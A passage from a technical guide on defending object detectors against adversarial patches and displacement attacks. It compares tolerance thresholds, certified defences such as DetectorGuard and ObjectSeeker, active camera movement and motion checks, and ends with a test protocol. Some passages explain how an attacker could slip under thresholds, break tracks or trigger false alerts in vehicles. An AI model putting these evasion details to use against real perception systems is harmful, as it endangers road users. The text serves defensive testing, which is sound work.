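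The dip at 0.2 metres probably means little. The two patrols count equally in the average, so missing one of the short patrol's four changes in a single run lowers the figure by 2.5 points. A defender would want a tighter threshold mainly to catch small displacements, but the results don't show how many each threshold would catch, because the changes on the short patrol were a backpack that appeared and later disappeared, an opened car door and a person who arrived. The test also didn't include any attempts to hide a change.

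A separate check controlled false changes far better than the threshold did. The program confirms a new point only if an earlier scan recorded something behind it, which proves that the space used to be empty. Without this check, the robot reported 130.4 small and 282.2 large false changes per patrol, while the share of objects found whole rose only from 89.4% to 93.9%. With the check, however, the program cannot confirm an object placed where the earlier scans did not cover.

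Small repeated movements are a problem at any threshold. If an object moves 0.2 metres between visits and the map keeps the points from every visit, the object is always within 0.2 metres of a recorded position, so the program never detects its arrival. The program might still detect that the original place is empty. A defender can make detection more likely by also comparing each visit with a fixed first map.

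### What a guarantee covers

The repairs described so far are supported only by tests, and a better attack may always overturn the results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal, gives such a guarantee against one adversarial patch of 32 × 32 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, about 0.6% of its area. For a certified object, the system either detects at least part of it or raises an alert, even if the attacker knows the whole defence and chooses any pattern for the patch.

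An ordinary detector runs alongside a second network that detects only signs that some object is present. If the second network finds a cluster of these signs where the detector reports no box, the system raises an alert. If only the detector reports an object, the system accepts the box, so the second network's misses don't affect the output in ordinary use.

The guarantee comes from limiting what each part of the second network can see. Each feature draws on a region only r = 33 pixels wide. If neighbouring features are s = 8 pixels apart, a patch p = 32 pixels wide can affect at most

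(p + r − 1)/s = (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8

features in each direction. That makes 64 of the 2,304 positions in the 48 × 48 feature map. The network also sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch cannot outvote the rest of the image as it did in the earlier toy example. The worst an attacker can do is erase the evidence at the positions the patch affects.

As a simplified example, suppose an object produces evidence at 10 × 10 positions and an alert requires 24. A patch can erase 64 of the 100, which leaves 36, so the object is certified. An object with 9 × 9 positions would have only 17 left and receive no guarantee. The method therefore protects large objects better than small ones.

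Certification requires checking every allowed patch position. On PASCAL VOC, with a version of YOLOv4 set to find 80% of objects, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was close to the object and 7.5% when it was on the object. On KITTI's street scenes, they certified 30.6%, 10.9% and 2.1%. An object without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the proof assumes the worst possible patch.

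DetectorGuard lowered average precision on VOC only from 92.9% to 92.4%, but it gave false alerts on 4.0% of unaltered VOC images and 1.7% of unaltered KITTI images. At 30 frames a second, 1.7% is about one false alert every two seconds, though the alerts would probably come in bursts. An alert counts as a success for the defence, so the guarantee doesn't stop an adversary from triggering alerts to make a vehicle hand control back to its driver.

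### Detecting the object on half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) works without alerts and without knowing where the patch is. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides, which gives 120 extra images. If the patch fits entirely on one side of at least one line, some of these images contain none of it, and the detector may still find the object in what remains.

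It then has to merge the boxes from all these images without letting the attacker interfere. It discards a box from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker could therefore use a false box in the full image to remove a correct one, but only if the false box covers most of the correct one. This gives a lower limit on how much of the object some final box must cover:

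(0.6 × area of the masked box − area of the masked box outside the object) / area of the object.

Suppose the object has an area of 100 and, in a clean masked image, the detector draws a box of area 50 that lies entirely inside the object. The limit is 0.6 × 50/100, so some final box covers more than 30% of the object whatever the attacker does. If 20 of the box's 50 units lie outside the object, the limit falls to 10%. If 30 lie outside, the limit falls to zero and this box gives no guarantee.

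Xiang and colleagues compared the two systems using the same detector, YOLOR, and a patch covering 1% of the image. ObjectSeeker's figures also reflect a guarantee that the label is correct, which DetectorGuard's do not.

| Position of the patch | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
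| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker's improvement requires a lot of computation. DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when the time allowed per image was less than about 20 ordinary detector runs. Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics processors and other optimisations could bring ObjectSeeker to 25 frames a second on VOC. Without an attack, ObjectSeeker's average precision was 92.9%, compared with 94.3% for the unprotected detector.

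The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because by default any overlap between a final box and the object counts. A box that covers only 10% of a pedestrian would satisfy it, but its IoU with her true box could not exceed 0.1, so a tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.2 would not match it to her existing track. The guarantee sets no upper limit on box size either, so an oversized box could count as a detection without locating the object.

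Both systems assume a single patch. In a test on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far away, but only 5.1% when they were on the object. To remove both patches, it had to combine masks in pairs, which multiplies the number of detector runs.

Neither guarantee covers an ordinary blind spot. DetectorGuard certifies only objects that the system already detects in the unaltered image, and ObjectSeeker must detect the object in a masked image without the patch. If a detector misses a pedestrian because of where she stands, there may be no correct detection to protect. Each proof also applies to only one image, so certifying a car in one position doesn't certify the same car half a metre further on.

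### Checking against a second signal

Another view of the scene can provide evidence that the first image lacks. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes REIN-EAD, which moves the camera when the scene is unclear. One network combines each new image with what it has inferred from the earlier ones, and another chooses the next movement. An earlier version chose the movement expected to yield the most information in a single step, and often returned to viewpoints it had already tried. REIN-EAD learns by trial and error to plan several steps ahead, with rewards for reducing both its errors and its uncertainty.

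Yang and colleagues report a 95% reduction in attack success across several tasks, including object detection for driving, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. They also report that the defence works against new attacks and against attackers who know about it. If the reduction is relative, an attack that succeeded 80% of the time would now succeed 4% of the time, and one that succeeded 20% of the time would fall to 1%.

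A second view could also help with positional blind spots. If a camera covers 50 degrees with 1,000 pixels, turning it by 2 degrees shifts everything in the image by about 40 pixels, enough to move a small object out of a narrow blind band. But a program that turns the camera when the detector's output is uncertain may not turn it if the detector misses an object and reports an empty road with high confidence. A second look also takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second.

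Motion is another possible check, because each type of object can plausibly move only in certain ways. In the earlier tracker example, two false boxes gave a stationary object 100 pixels wide a sideways velocity of 20 pixels per frame. If that object is a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, the track moves sideways at 39 km/h, which no car can do. A pipeline that knows the car's distance and its own movement could reject such a track.

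An attacker who knows about the check would use smaller shifts. Suppose the pipeline rejects any car that moves sideways faster than 2 metres a second, or 3.7 pixels per frame. With the same tracker settings and a minimum IoU of 0.3, the attacker can still break the track, but has to control the detector for 12 frames instead of two. The check does not help when the detector never finds an object, because that object has no track. It also helps little against pedestrians who change their walking speed to confuse a tracker, since their movements are normal.

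A second signal helps most when it fails independently of the first. If a camera and another sensor each miss 10% of objects independently, both miss the same object 1% of the time. If the second sensor misses half of the objects that the camera misses, this rises to 5%, and an adversary will look for the cases that both sensors miss.

### How the repairs compare

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | Result against the next attack | What it leaves open |
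|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on found failures | Training images | New images and training | MetaOD's was not tested | Neighbouring and new blind spots |
| Adversarial training | Training process | 44 hours on eight processors for PBCAT | Held in part | Positions, and later patches |
| Tighter tolerance | A threshold | Four times as many false changes | No attacker in the test | Movements below the threshold |
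| Certified defence | Processing around the detector | A second network, or 120 extra detector runs | Held for certified objects | Most objects when the patch is on them |
| Moving the camera | Viewpoint | Time and a movable camera | 95% reduction, according to Yang and colleagues | Confident misses |

A defender could combine these repairs, for example by retraining a detector on the placements found to fool it and checking its output against another sensor. The combination needs its own test, because an attacker will optimise against the whole system.

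### A test protocol for a repaired detector

Before retraining, the defender should set aside some of the failed placements, object models and backgrounds, so that the repaired detector can be tested on combinations it has never seen. A small number of successes is weak evidence of a repair, because a detector that still misses 10% of objects in the old blind spot has a 12% chance of finding the object in all of 20 independent renders. The table shows how many renders without a miss are needed to rule out a given miss rate with 95% confidence.

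| Miss rate to rule out | Independent renders without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

The tester also has to check the area around the old blind spot, because retraining may have moved it. The steps between test positions should be no larger than the smallest blind spot that matters. If a blind spot is 10 pixels wide and high, a grid with steps of 20 pixels in both directions has only a 25% chance of hitting it. The test should also include small changes in distance and angle, since some detectors fail at one angle and work again after a turn of 10 degrees.

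Next, an adaptive attacker who knows the repair repeats the search from the beginning. PBCAT's much higher scores against old patches showed that replaying old failures is not enough. The attacker should have at least as many queries as in the original search, and the tester should record how many queries it takes to find a new failure. If the number rises from 100 to 10,000, the repair has made the attack much harder without removing every weakness. Several rounds of attack and repair are better than one. Each round needs its own control and should retest all earlier failures to catch any that return.

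The tester should measure ordinary accuracy on unaltered recordings like those the system will process in use. Results should be reported separately for small and large objects and for different parts of the image, because an unchanged overall average can hide a new weakness. A retrained detector should be compared with a copy that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary images. Otherwise the tester cannot tell whether any improvement came from the added failures or just from more training.

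The last test counts false alarms, including in scenes where the former blind spot is empty. A detector that has learned to always report a car there would pass every test that contains a car. Even one false report in 10,000 frames amounts to about 11 an hour at 30 frames a second. A tracker that requires six detections before it starts a track removes most isolated false reports, but a shadow or a road marking can cause the same error in every frame. The tester should therefore count false alarms both at the detector and at the output of the whole pipeline.
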